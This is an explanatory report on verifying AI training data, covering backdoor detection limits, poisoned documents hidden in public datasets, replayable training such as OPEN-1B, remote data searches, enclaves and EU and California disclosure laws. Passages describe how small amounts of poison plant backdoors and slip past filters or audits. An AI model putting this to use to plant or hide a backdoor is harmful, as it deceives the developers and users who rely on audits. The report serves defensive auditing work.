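A behaviour can be too rare for a random sample of prompts to reveal, even if it has no secret trigger. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), Elias Kempf and colleagues compared a fine-tuned model with its original on 1,000 ordinary prompts. The fine-tuned model had learned to assume that the user was a woman. Neither of two comparison methods detected this, because the assumption seldom affected the model's replies to those prompts. Both methods reported real differences, but these were side effects of the fine-tuning. A few questions about the user's gender would have been a better test than another thousand random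 prompts, but an auditor would have had to think of asking them.

### What nobody can certify

Better tests will not remove the problem entirely, because some backdoors cannot feasibly be detected. Theorists have proved this assuming that certain mathematical problems used in cryptography are too hard for any realistic computer to solve. The proof does not imply that the backdoors people actually plant are of this kind. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite it and conclude that no detector can be complete and that researchers can only compare detectors on a given class of backdoors. A developer or regulator can therefore honestly report that a model passed a particular scan with a known detection rate, but not that it contains nothing hidden.

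With the training data, an auditor could also search for the examples that taught the behaviour, though there may be very few of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research in which a nearly constant number of poisoned examples was enough to plant a backdoor, even in large models, so these examples can make up a smaller share of a larger training set. Poisoned documents can go unnoticed even in data that anyone can download.

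The auditor would also need assurance that the data was complete, since a dishonest developer, or an employee acting alone, could leave out the incriminating part. Suspicious examples would give the auditor a specific trigger to test on the weights, which could show within minutes whether the model has a backdoor. If the auditor found no such examples, the behaviour could still have come from the reward system or from missing data.

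## LAION-5B and OPEN-1B: what published training data adds

A few developers publish their training data, and anyone can search it. The best-known discovery from such a search concerns LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption. The non-profit LAION released the list, and developers used parts of it to train the Stable Diffusion image generators. Thiel (2023) reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse.

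### How Stanford searched LAION-5B

Viewing or possessing child sexual abuse images is a federal crime in the United States, and 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) notes that most American institutions may not view them even to verify them. David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, described a way around this restriction in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

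1. LAION had already estimated how likely each image was to be sexually explicit. Thiel started with the highest-scoring links and submitted them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image and compares its digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images.
2. He sent the matching links to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff can lawfully view the images and confirm what they show.
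3. The dataset was linked to a mathematical representation of each image. Thiel used these to find hundreds of thousands of images resembling the confirmed ones, and submitted those to PhotoDNA too.
4. To find abuse images that were not on any list, he used a classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation. He also compared the exact fingerprints in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

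Thiel found 3,226 suspected images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, about one in every 5.8 million entries in LAION-5B. The true number was probably higher, because about 30% of the links he checked no longer worked and the lists of known images are incomplete. His "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what he had found.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. LAION (2024) later complained that it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist, one day before publication. The complaint was reasonable, because earlier notice would have let LAION remove the links sooner.

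LAION obtained about 16 million fingerprints from child protection organisations, found 2,236 matching links, and removed them along with tens of millions of other entries. Deleting only the matching links would have let anyone identify them by comparing the old list with the new one. LAION released the cleaned list of 5.5 billion links, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the matching links were probably dead, and says this refutes claims of many thousands. But the figure is an upper bound only for images the organisations already knew about. LAION also matched exact fingerprints, which change if someone edits or resizes the image, so it could have missed altered copies.

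### Why the search needed public data

Thiel told Hendrix that he could do the analysis only because the training material was public. Stable Diffusion's weights could not have settled whether that material included abuse images, because a model that can generate such images may have learned to do so by combining adult pornography with ordinary pictures of children.

Amazon found the same kind of material in its unpublished training data. In 2025 it reported more than a million suspected items to NCMEC after removing them. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), NCMEC could not act on the reports because Amazon had not said where the items came from. In April 2026 Amazon (2026) told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that its staff had since reviewed all 1,098,047 items, confirmed only 4,376 and found that the rest were false alarms.

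The original total was about 250 times too high, but the public couldn't have known that from the total alone. The Senate Judiciary Committee says Amazon now checks detections by hand before reporting them and includes the source links. Outsiders still have to take the figure of 4,376 on trust. However, Amazon scanned its data for known images before training, which LAION could have done before releasing its list. A company can therefore clean its training data without publishing it, but outsiders can't check how well it did so.

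Even public data may differ from the data a model was trained on. Stability AI told 404 Media that it had trained its models on a filtered subset of LAION-5B. Anyone who downloads the images now will also miss those that have since disappeared from the web. To support a safety claim about a particular model, outsiders need evidence that the published weights were trained on the published data.

### Why repeated training gives different weights

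The obvious way to check published training data is to train the model on it again and compare the results. This is very expensive for a large model, and the new weights would almost certainly differ from the old ones even if the developer had been honest about the data.

The main reason is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each calculation, so the order of an addition can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits:

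(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

In the first sum, the computer rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice. In the second, it adds the small numbers first, and together they are large enough to change the rounded total.

Training a model involves an enormous number of additions. An AI chip splits a long sum into parts and adds them in parallel, and different chips combine the parts in different orders, which can change the result slightly. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a tiny difference early on affects everything afterwards. Software often has a "deterministic" setting that makes a calculation repeatable on one machine, but another type of chip may still give a different answer.

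An auditor who repeats the training and gets slightly different weights can't tell whether the difference came from rounding or from documents the developer kept secret.

### Proofs that allow for rounding

Jia and colleagues proposed a partial solution in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The developer keeps a log of the training, including intermediate versions of the weights, called checkpoints, and a record of the data used between them. An auditor then repeats parts of the training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) adapts this to show that a developer used no other dataset. The auditor first tests whether the initial weights look random, because the developer might have trained on secret data before the log began. The auditor then chooses some checkpoints, repeats the training from each one, and rejects the proof if

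distance between the repeated weights and the logged weights > tolerance

The tolerance must be large enough to allow for rounding, which also makes cheating possible. As *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out, several different checkpoints could fall within the tolerance, so the test shows only that the logged checkpoint is plausible. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites later work in which researchers generated false proofs with little computation.

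*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a broader kind of check called proof-of-training-data, which is any procedure that lets a developer convince an auditor of what data produced a model. One method requires the developer to commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Another uses the fact that models temporarily overfit to text they have just seen, so a checkpoint saved soon after a document should predict that document unusually well. Membership inference on a finished model is harder because this effect has had time to fade. The paper's methods caught every attack known from earlier research on proof-of-learning, but their evidence is statistical and they could miss a small addition to the data.

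Cryptographic proofs can be much stricter, but *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes them as computationally demanding and some as limited to tiny models. It proposes a less demanding method that checks a random sample of the training and can also provide evidence that a developer did not use particular data.

Another option is attested training, in which a secure area of the chip runs the training and signs a record of the code, data and resulting weights. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers have demonstrated it only for small models and fine-tuning. Users would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer.

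### How to replay a step of OPEN-1B

In September 2026 Gensyn released OPEN-1B, a language model whose training anyone can repeat bit for bit. An auditor who repeats it no longer has to allow for small differences, because any difference means something is wrong. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works.

1. **Fixed arithmetic.** Gensyn's software, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every supported chip. It also removes smaller differences between chips. Apple's graphics chips, for example, treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes the other chips do the same.
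2. **A single stream of data.** The random seed determines the order of all the documents. The software joins them into one long stream and cuts it into numbered pieces. Adding more chips changes which chip processes a piece, but not when the model learns from it.
3. **Checkpoints and hashes.** Gensyn saved the model every 100 steps and recorded a hash at every step. A hash is a short code computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. These hashes cover the weights, the training text and other details of the calculation.
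4. **Replay.** An auditor's computer does the work of all 48 original chips, one after another, and adds up their results in the original order. If the hash matches the published one, the step is correct. The auditor can use an ordinary graphics card, an Apple laptop or even a standard processor.
5. **Shared auditing.** Many people replay different steps and between them cover the whole run.

OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. Training took about a month on 48 Nvidia H100 chips. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on an eight-H100 server, one chip would need about 16 minutes for a typical step and about two and a half years for the full run. A laptop would need far longer, so the auditors have to share the work.

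Exact arithmetic also slowed Gensyn's training. On the full set of chips, its software ran about five times slower than a standard system, or nearly seven times slower if the time needed to compute the hashes is included. Gensyn therefore trained OPEN-1B on only a tenth as much text as the comparable OLMo 2 1B. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, against 31.9 for OLMo.

The method has other limits. OPEN-1B is a base model that was not trained with reinforcement learning, the stage in which Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have gained much of its hacking ability. Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps as proprietary, so auditors who can't read its source code would have to trust Gensyn's software to check Gensyn's model.

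### How many steps auditors need to check

Suppose a developer secretly swaps in different text at step 40,000. An auditor who replays that step with the published text will get the wrong hash. But step 40,001 will replay perfectly, because the auditor starts from weights that already include the change, so someone has to check step 40,000 itself to catch the swap.

If the developer altered k of the N steps, and auditors replay m different steps chosen at random, the chance that they catch at least one altered step is

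1 − C(N − k, m) ÷ C(N, m) ≈ 1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ

where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m steps from N. The approximation works well when k is small. For OPEN-1B, N is 80,957.

| Altered steps | Chance of catching one with 1,000 replays | Chance with 10,000 replays | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 12.4% | about 76,900 |
| 10 | 11.7% | 73.2% | about 21,000 |
| 100 | 71.2% | over 99.99% | about 2,400 |

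Random checks are good at catching a developer who used secret data throughout training, but much worse at catching a backdoor. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few poisoned documents can be enough to plant one. A typical training step of OPEN-1B used about 4.7 million tokens, or roughly 3,500 documents of average length, so a developer might fit all the poisoned documents into a single step. They may affect the model less that way than if they were spread across the run, but auditors couldn't count on that.

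To rule out a single altered step, auditors have to replay every step. If they picked steps at random without coordinating, they would need about 960,000 replays on average to cover the whole run, because they would repeat each other's work. Assigning the steps would avoid the repetition. Anyone relying on the result would also have to trust that the auditors had replayed their share. Donaghy and colleagues did not report how many steps outsiders had replayed.

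### Poisoned data in plain sight

Even a complete audit would show only that Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on the data it published. If that data contained poisoned documents, every hash would still match. Donaghy and colleagues claim that their method can expose backdoors planted with *undisclosed* data, which is narrower than claiming that the model has no backdoor.

Zingg and colleagues argue that published data can hide a backdoor very well. OPEN-1B's dataset has 332 million documents, mostly web pages, and reading one per second would take more than ten years. Software can search much faster, but it needs a description of what to look for. Thiel had lists of known abuse images, but nobody has a comparable list of poisoned documents. Zingg and colleagues cite research in which attackers disguised the poison, for example by encrypting the harmful ability until a trigger appears.

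If an auditor finds a poisoned document, the developer can say that someone else posted it online and that the company collected it by accident, which may well be true. Zingg and colleagues suggest one way to limit a dishonest developer's choices. The developer would first publish a hash of the whole dataset, and a public source of random numbers would then determine which documents the model learns from and in what order. The developer might have to plant more poison to be sure that enough of it was selected, which would make the poison easier to find. They say this idea needs more research.

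Datasets that consist of links have a further weakness, because whoever controls a linked page can replace its contents. After researchers studied this kind of attack, LAION computed fingerprints of its images in early 2023 so that users could detect replacements. It later used the same fingerprints to find the abuse images.

Zingg and colleagues also argue that openness can help attackers. Someone who knows how a developer filters its data can write poisoned text that passes the filter. Seeing which languages are rare in the data may also make it easier to find one in which the model's safeguards are weak. These are real risks, but attackers who have a model's weights can already fine-tune away its refusals or try every language. The argument about filters is more worrying, because filtering is harder to undo.

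### The case for publishing anyway

Zingg and colleagues list OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, and the Swiss model Apertus among the fully open language models. Supporters of such models have reasons for wanting the training data besides catching dishonest developers. *K2-V2* (2025) describes another fully open model, with 70 billion parameters, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The paper argues that it is difficult to trace a model's strengths and weaknesses to their origins without the training data. It adds that reinforcement learning methods often give different results in different studies, probably because of unseen differences in what the base models had learned.

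LAION responded to the discovery in its dataset by arguing that open data lets a wide community keep checking and improving it. Thiel had expected people to blame open-source models for what he found. He told Hendrix that companies with closed models should also let outsiders audit their data, because he suspected they had the same problem to varying degrees.

Zingg and colleagues accept some of these benefits. With the data, anyone can search for leaked test questions, and regulators can examine whether a developer took enough care to remove hazardous material. They mainly object that users still have to trust the developer. That is a serious problem if the developer is malicious, but most faults in a dataset are probably accidental. LAION had tried to filter out illegal images and failed, and it withdrew the dataset without anyone having to prove which models had learned from it.

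Public scrutiny can still be slow. According to 404 Media, someone reported a suspicious entry in LAION-5B to Hugging Face in August 2022, and one of the dataset's engineers replied seven months later. Thiel did not begin a systematic search until September 2023.

Publishing data also exposes developers to lawsuits, because a copyright owner can search the dataset and prove it includes their work. Zingg and colleagues say this risk has already led developers to publish less of their training data. Some now release most of it and withhold the parts they have no right to redistribute.

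## The OpenMined pilot: querying training data that stays private

A developer that won't publish its training data could still let outsiders search it, by running their searches on its own computers and sending back only the results. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a trial of this. OpenMined makes PySyft, free software for analysing data without receiving a copy of it. OpenMined's partner in the trial was EleutherAI, one of the groups behind the biology-filtering experiment. EleutherAI hosted a private dataset, and an outside evaluator searched it for documents about biological agents.

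### How the search worked

The dataset had more than 200,000 documents. Most were web pages from a public collection, but UK AISI also supplied a private set with a lot of sensitive information about the three agents in the search. The agents were the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, influenza viruses, and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which can make children and elderly people ill. OpenMined chose these fairly harmless agents as stand-ins for dangerous pathogens.

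1. The evaluator studied mock data, which had the same structure as the real dataset but invented contents.
2. The evaluator wrote a search program and tried it on the mock data.
3. EleutherAI reviewed the program and could approve it or ask for changes.
4. The approved program ran on the real data, which stayed with EleutherAI.
5. EleutherAI inspected the results and released a summary, but not the documents.

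The program used a standard method called TF-IDF, which in its simplest form gives each document a score for a search word:

score = times the word appears in the document × ln(total documents ÷ documents containing the word)

The logarithm gives rare words more weight. If 20 of 200,000 documents contain "subtilis", the logarithm is ln 10,000, or about 9.2. For a word found in half the documents, it is about 0.7. But each search in the pilot used a single word, so the logarithm was the same for every document and the method did little more than count keywords.

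### What the evaluator found

OpenMined already had a list of the dangerous documents, so it could check the search results against it. Precision is the share of flagged documents that were on the list, and recall is the share of listed documents that the search flagged.

| Search word | Documents flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 0.01% (about 20) | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 0.03% (about 60) | 11% | 60% |
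| influenza | 0.03% (about 60) | 21% | 57% |

OpenMined put the total at roughly 60 documents, which is less than the sum of the three rows, perhaps because some documents matched more than one word.

Nearly nine in ten documents flagged for RSV were false alarms. Many may have been harmless web pages that mentioned the virus, in which case the search worked but the word was a poor sign of danger. The recall figures are also imprecise because there were few dangerous documents. The RSV percentages are consistent with a search that found six of ten dangerous documents, which gives a 95% confidence interval for recall of 26% to 88%.

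OpenMined says it wanted only a yes-or-no answer about whether the data contained the agents. A search that misses 40% of the documents can still provide that, but the answer is not very useful, since almost any large collection of web pages will mention influenza. A developer that says it filtered its data is claiming that hardly any dangerous documents remain, so an auditor needs to know how many the search would miss.

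If ten dangerous documents slipped through a developer's filter and the search had an independent 60% chance of finding each one, it would miss all ten only about once in 10,000 tries. But the misses in the pilot were not independent. Many of the missed documents were about products and laboratory reagents, so a search could overlook every document of that type.

In a real audit, the evaluator would not have a list of the dangerous documents, so they could not calculate precision or recall. OpenMined therefore recommends measuring a search's accuracy on other data first. It says the collaboration took "several months" but does not say how long the search or the review took.

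### What keywords miss and owners can refuse

Keyword searches miss documents that use other words, such as "flu" or "H1N1" for influenza, or another language. OpenMined thinks "subtilis" did best because it has few written variations. The team considered semantic search, which compares meanings, but did not test it. Even a good search for hacking terms might not find the ordinary programming exercises that could have made Kimi K3.1 Pro better at hacking.

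Results would be harder to review with larger datasets. If a search of OPEN-1B's 332 million documents flagged the same proportion as in the pilot, the owner would have to inspect roughly 100,000 documents before releasing anything.

The owner has a lot of control in this arrangement. The evaluator dealt with the owner directly, whereas researchers seeking drug-trial data can apply through platforms such as YODA and Vivli. An owner could reject a search that might embarrass it, or run the search and then withhold the result. EleutherAI has published training data for other models, so its cooperation is weak evidence of what a company with competitors would allow.

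Withholding results is the easier problem to fix. The owner could agree to a search before seeing the answer, and the software could send the result straight to the evaluator. Evaluators could also publish a list of the searches the owner rejected, so readers would know what nobody had checked.

### Proving that it is the right dataset

The pilot's evaluator had to trust that EleutherAI had run the approved program on the promised data and reported the result honestly. OpenMined left checking this to future work. OpenMined also calls the dataset a model's training data but does not name a model trained on it. An auditor of a real model would also need evidence that the dataset was complete and that the released weights were trained on it.

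Secure hardware can solve part of this problem. Attested training uses secure areas of a chip, called enclaves, whose contents even the computer's operator cannot read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* that the manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a hash of the software running in the enclave. Both sides can compare this hash with the one they expect before sending in anything confidential. If EleutherAI had loaded its dataset into an enclave, the evaluator could have confirmed that the approved search ran on that data and that nobody changed the result. But EleutherAI could still have loaded the wrong dataset.

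To show that the model was trained on the dataset, the developer has to keep a log of the training, as in proof-of-learning. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes keeping the log private by giving the auditor only hashes of the data and weights. A group of computers with no outside connection and no permanent storage would then check the log itself. For an open-weight model, anyone could check that the last weights in the log matched the published ones.

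A signed statement is an easier option. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a way to sign a list of dataset hashes and tie it to a specific model file, so nobody can pass it off as describing a different model. The signature shows who made the claim, but the list could still leave out a dataset.

### What secure hardware and proofs cost

Enclaves add little computing overhead, less than 5% according to Trask and colleagues, but the demand on people's time is larger. In 2024 OpenMined, Anthropic and UK AISI tested an enclave using an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of data. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and doing the computation took 71 seconds of that.

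Google DeepMind has since used the same approach with real secrets. In August 2026 it let two outside organisations, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google could not see the questions and the testers could not see the weights. Testers of open-weight models don't need this arrangement, but the pilot is good evidence that a large company will put something valuable in an enclave for outsiders to examine.

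The testers still had to trust Google in some ways. Some of the model's software was proprietary, so outsiders could not inspect all the code in the enclave. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's services also verified the enclave's signed report. An auditor who suspected a developer of cheating would want someone else to verify it.

FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a research meeting held in May, reports that current enclaves are impractical for training large models and offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. A text search needs far less computing power than training, so developers could probably run one in an enclave today.

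Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data used in it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit that uses such proofs. The developer first publishes codes that commit it to a specific dataset and set of weights without revealing either, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then ask questions about the data and receive a proof with each answer. This is almost exactly what the pilot lacked, though a developer could still refuse to answer.

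The proofs are far too slow for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems. ZkAudit took 328 seconds to prove one training step for an image model with 3.5 million parameters, and Kaizen took 882 seconds per step for a model with 10.1 million. At Kaizen's speed, proving as many steps as OPEN-1B's training had would take about 2.3 years even for that small model, and OPEN-1B is about 160 times larger.

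Liang and colleagues estimate that their method needs less than a minute for models with over a billion parameters, but it proves only how well a finished model scores on text that the auditor chooses. If the weights are open, anyone can calculate that score directly. Proofs of fine-tuning are closer to practical use. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes proofs for a fine-tuning method that trains only a small number of added weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, checking the proof took under four seconds, but generating the cryptographic codes that fix the weights took about nine minutes.

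*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) estimated in June 2026 that a working prototype for the largest models was about three years away and would slow training by less than 10%. The paper also lists 13 unsolved research and engineering problems, so the three-year estimate could easily be wrong.

### Why developers refuse access

Developers worry that outsiders will leak their trade secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that an evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Remote searches reduce this risk because the evaluator never receives the documents. But a count of the documents from each website would still reveal a good deal about how the developer built its dataset.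 The developer can refuse requests for such counts, including some that an auditor needs to check a claim about filtering.

Personal data raises a similar problem. A search for a person's name together with a disease could reveal a diagnosis even if it returns only a count of 1. The owner could refuse to release small counts, but a safety audit often depends on them. A rule against releasing any count below 50 would have hidden the pilot's result for "subtilis", and could also hide the few poisoned documents that create a backdoor.

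Remote searching works best for hazardous content, because an evaluator can learn that a dataset includes dangerous biology without reading the material. But someone still has to read the flagged documents to rule out false alarms. OpenMined suggests that the developer could release a small sample to the evaluator. For the most dangerous material, a vetted third party could review it instead, as the Canadian Centre for Child Protection did with images from LAION-5B.

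The arrangement does little to reduce the risk of copyright lawsuits, because a search result can be evidence against the developer even if the search itself was secure. An evaluator could promise to ask only about safety, but a developer might still worry about later searches.

Access also takes up employees' time. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms for evaluations and a single contact person at each company. They think safeguards from other industries, such as nondisclosure agreements and temporary accounts, can probably handle the security risks. That is plausible for trade secrets, but a nondisclosure agreement would not necessarily stop a court from ordering a company to hand over the results.

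### The agreement with CAISI

In March 2026 CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, agreed to work with OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI when the data, models or test questions have to stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says they will use PySyft and that the research will inform voluntary standards. It gives AI's effect on workers' productivity as an example of what they might measure, but it does not mention searching training data or name any developer that has agreed to take part.

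As of early December, NIST's list of CAISI news included no results from the agreement. It included a draft guide to measuring how much AI improves people's performance, open for comment until February 2027, but did not connect the guide to the work with OpenMined.

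## Disclosure rules for AI training data

A developer can refuse a remote search of its training data, but some laws now require it to describe the data publicly. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data, and a similar California law took effect in January 2026. The US federal government has relied on voluntary testing and audits instead. Of the three tests applied to the drug-trial rules, usefulness to outsiders matters most here, because a developer could comply fully with a disclosure law and outsiders might still be unable to check its safety claims.

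### Europe's public summary

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the model's training content. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some other duties, but the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) confirms that this one still applies to them. The company must publish the summary by the day of release, on its own website and wherever else it distributes the model, so the summary for an open-weight model on Hugging Face must appear alongside the weights.

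The summary has to cover every stage of training, from pre-training to post-training. This is useful for a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose hacking skill Moonshot traced to the later stages.

Companies fill in a standard template. The right-hand column below shows how the template applies to one safety claim, that a developer removed text about dangerous pathogens before training.

| Part of the template | What the developer has to report | What a reader would learn about a pathogen filter |
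|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, release date and any existing model it modifies | Nothing |
| Amount of text | One of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more | Almost nothing |
| General characteristics | Types of content, languages and the latest collection date | Almost nothing |
| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones, a general description of the rest | Which collections to search, and perhaps how the developer selected from them |
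| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | Nothing |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Very little |
| Scraped websites | Crawlers, dates, kinds of site and the largest domains | Whether the developer used a large biology site, but not which pages |
| User data | Whether there is any, and which products it came from | Nothing |
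| AI-generated data | Which models generated it | Nothing |
| Other sources | A description in the developer's words | Very little |
| Processing | How the developer respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content | Nothing, unless the developer volunteers it |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. For scraped websites, the developer must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. A company that scraped a million domains would list 100,000 of them, though a small or medium-sized company would list only 1,000. The list leaves out websites whose content the developer obtained through a public collection such as Common Crawl, so a developer that relied on Common Crawl could name just the collection.

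Developers do not have to reveal individual documents or the proportions in which they mixed their sources. The Commission says it wanted to protect trade secrets, including "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". Filtering is a form of curation, so the template lets developers withhold much of the information a safety reviewer would need.

### Two models with nearly the same summary

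Suppose O'Brien and colleagues had to complete the EU template for two of their biology models, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text.

Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens, so both would fall in the middle size range. A filtered model would stay in that range even if the filter had removed 99% of the text and nobody had replaced it. The two summaries would also list the same public datasets, because a filtered version of a collection does not count as a new dataset under the template.

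The section on illegal content would not help either, because it covers material such as child sexual abuse images and terrorist content, and published virology papers are generally legal. The instructions also exclude "data selection practices", such as selecting data to make a model more capable. Removing lawful text to make a model less capable seems to be the same kind of practice.

The summaries might differ in one place, because a developer that used only part of a large public dataset has to give its "general approach" to selecting that part. O'Brien and colleagues could write that they had removed documents containing specialist terms from research on biological threats, and a reader would know that a filter existed. But another developer could probably satisfy the requirement by writing that it had removed low-quality and unsafe documents. Neither answer would let an outsider calculate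 how much dangerous text remained.

The 3% threshold leaves another gap. If all 550 billion tokens came from public datasets, a dataset would need more than 16.5 billion tokens to count as large. The researchers used about 300 million tokens when they tried to teach the filtered models dangerous biology. A developer could therefore train on a public dataset of dangerous biology 55 times that size and describe it in general terms without naming it.

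A summary could still prove a filtering claim wrong. If Moonshot's summary for K3.1 Pro named a large collection of exploit guides among the new training data, the company would have trouble maintaining that it had removed the security material. If the summary named no such collection, the data might still include one that was too small to list. Moonshot's claim also covers reinforcement learning, but the template has no field for practice tasks or their scoring rules. The closest field is the free-text description of other sources.

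### Claims about where a model came from

The template is more useful for checking a model's origins. The Decoder suspected that K3 had learned from the outputs of a more capable model, but could not tell from K3's scores. In the section on AI-generated data, a developer has to name any model on the market whose outputs it used for training, and describe any that are not on the market, including its own. An honest answer from K3's developer would show whether the suspicion was right, and the developer would break the law if it answered falsely.

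A company that modifies someone else's model heavily enough to become its legal provider must name the original model, but it only has to describe the data it added. Auditors who look for backdoors by comparing a model with its earlier version could use this disclosure to find the original. They would still have to identify the original themselves for the many lightly modified copies that fall below the legal threshold.

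### How the EU can enforce the rule

The duty to publish a summary of training data began on 2 August 2025 for new models. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. They may leave gaps in these if the information is missing or would take disproportionate effort to find, provided they explain why.

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rule from 2 August 2026. It can order corrections or fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The FDA's experience with trial results suggests that a regulator with the power to impose large fines may not use it.

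The office may verify that a company has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular content was in the training data. An official could therefore notice a blank field or an implausible answer, but would not search the data for datasets the developer left out. Staff at ClinicalTrials.gov also review entries without seeing the underlying patient records, but outsiders can compare an entry with a journal article about the same trial. Most training datasets have no second public account to compare.

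### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California's AB 2013 applies to developers of generative AI that Californians can use. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), they must post a "high-level summary of the datasets" on their websites, covering at least twelve topics. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists among these topics the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, whether collection continues, and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information. Developers must also disclose whether they cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose.

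That last topic is closer to a filtering claim than anything the EU template requires. A developer that had removed dangerous biology from its training data could report that there. But a high-level answer could be a single sentence, and readers could not test it.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general in December 2025, days before the law took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), it called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that training datasets are valuable because they are not public. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. The trade-secret argument is fairly plausible for an unusual source that competitors have not thought of. It is much weaker for a statement that the data includes personal information, from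 which a competitor would learn almost nothing.

In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI data disclosure law while xAI's challenge continues. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he did not declare the law constitutional, and found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" in its brief (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, May 2026).

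The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argued in a July brief that large technology companies control what the public can learn about how their systems work, and that transparency laws can break this monopoly on information (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). CAIDP, a group that supports the law, wrote in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that it expected an appeal ruling later in the year, but there was apparently still none by early December. It also said that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

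### Who benefits from the summaries

The EU designed its summary largely for copyright holders. The European Commission's *General FAQ* uses them as its example of people the summary should help, and the template has a section on copyright opt-outs. The Commission also recommends that developers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular website too small to appear on the published list.

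The domain list is more useful to copyright holders than to safety reviewers. A newspaper that finds its website on the list knows that the developer used its articles, and can ask for payment or sue. A safety reviewer who finds a scientific publisher there still doesn't know whether the developer removed the dangerous papers, or what the model learned from the rest.

However, the Commission also expects researchers to use the summaries to study the risks of training data. A summary that names a public dataset gives them the same starting point that Thiel had with LAION-5B. When someone finds a problem in a dataset, the summaries would help identify the models trained on it.

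A summary also commits the developer publicly to an account of its training data. The template has a field for links to earlier versions, so readers can see what the developer changed. If a leak, a lawsuit or a memorised passage later revealed a source that the developer should have listed, the summary could be as useful as the protocol was in Study 329.

But outsiders can show that a developer's summary is false only if it makes specific claims. They could disprove claims about which public datasets the developer used and which models it copied from, but a description of private data as "scientific and general text" leaves them little to disprove. As the template stands, the summaries therefore document a model's origins reasonably well but its filtering poorly.

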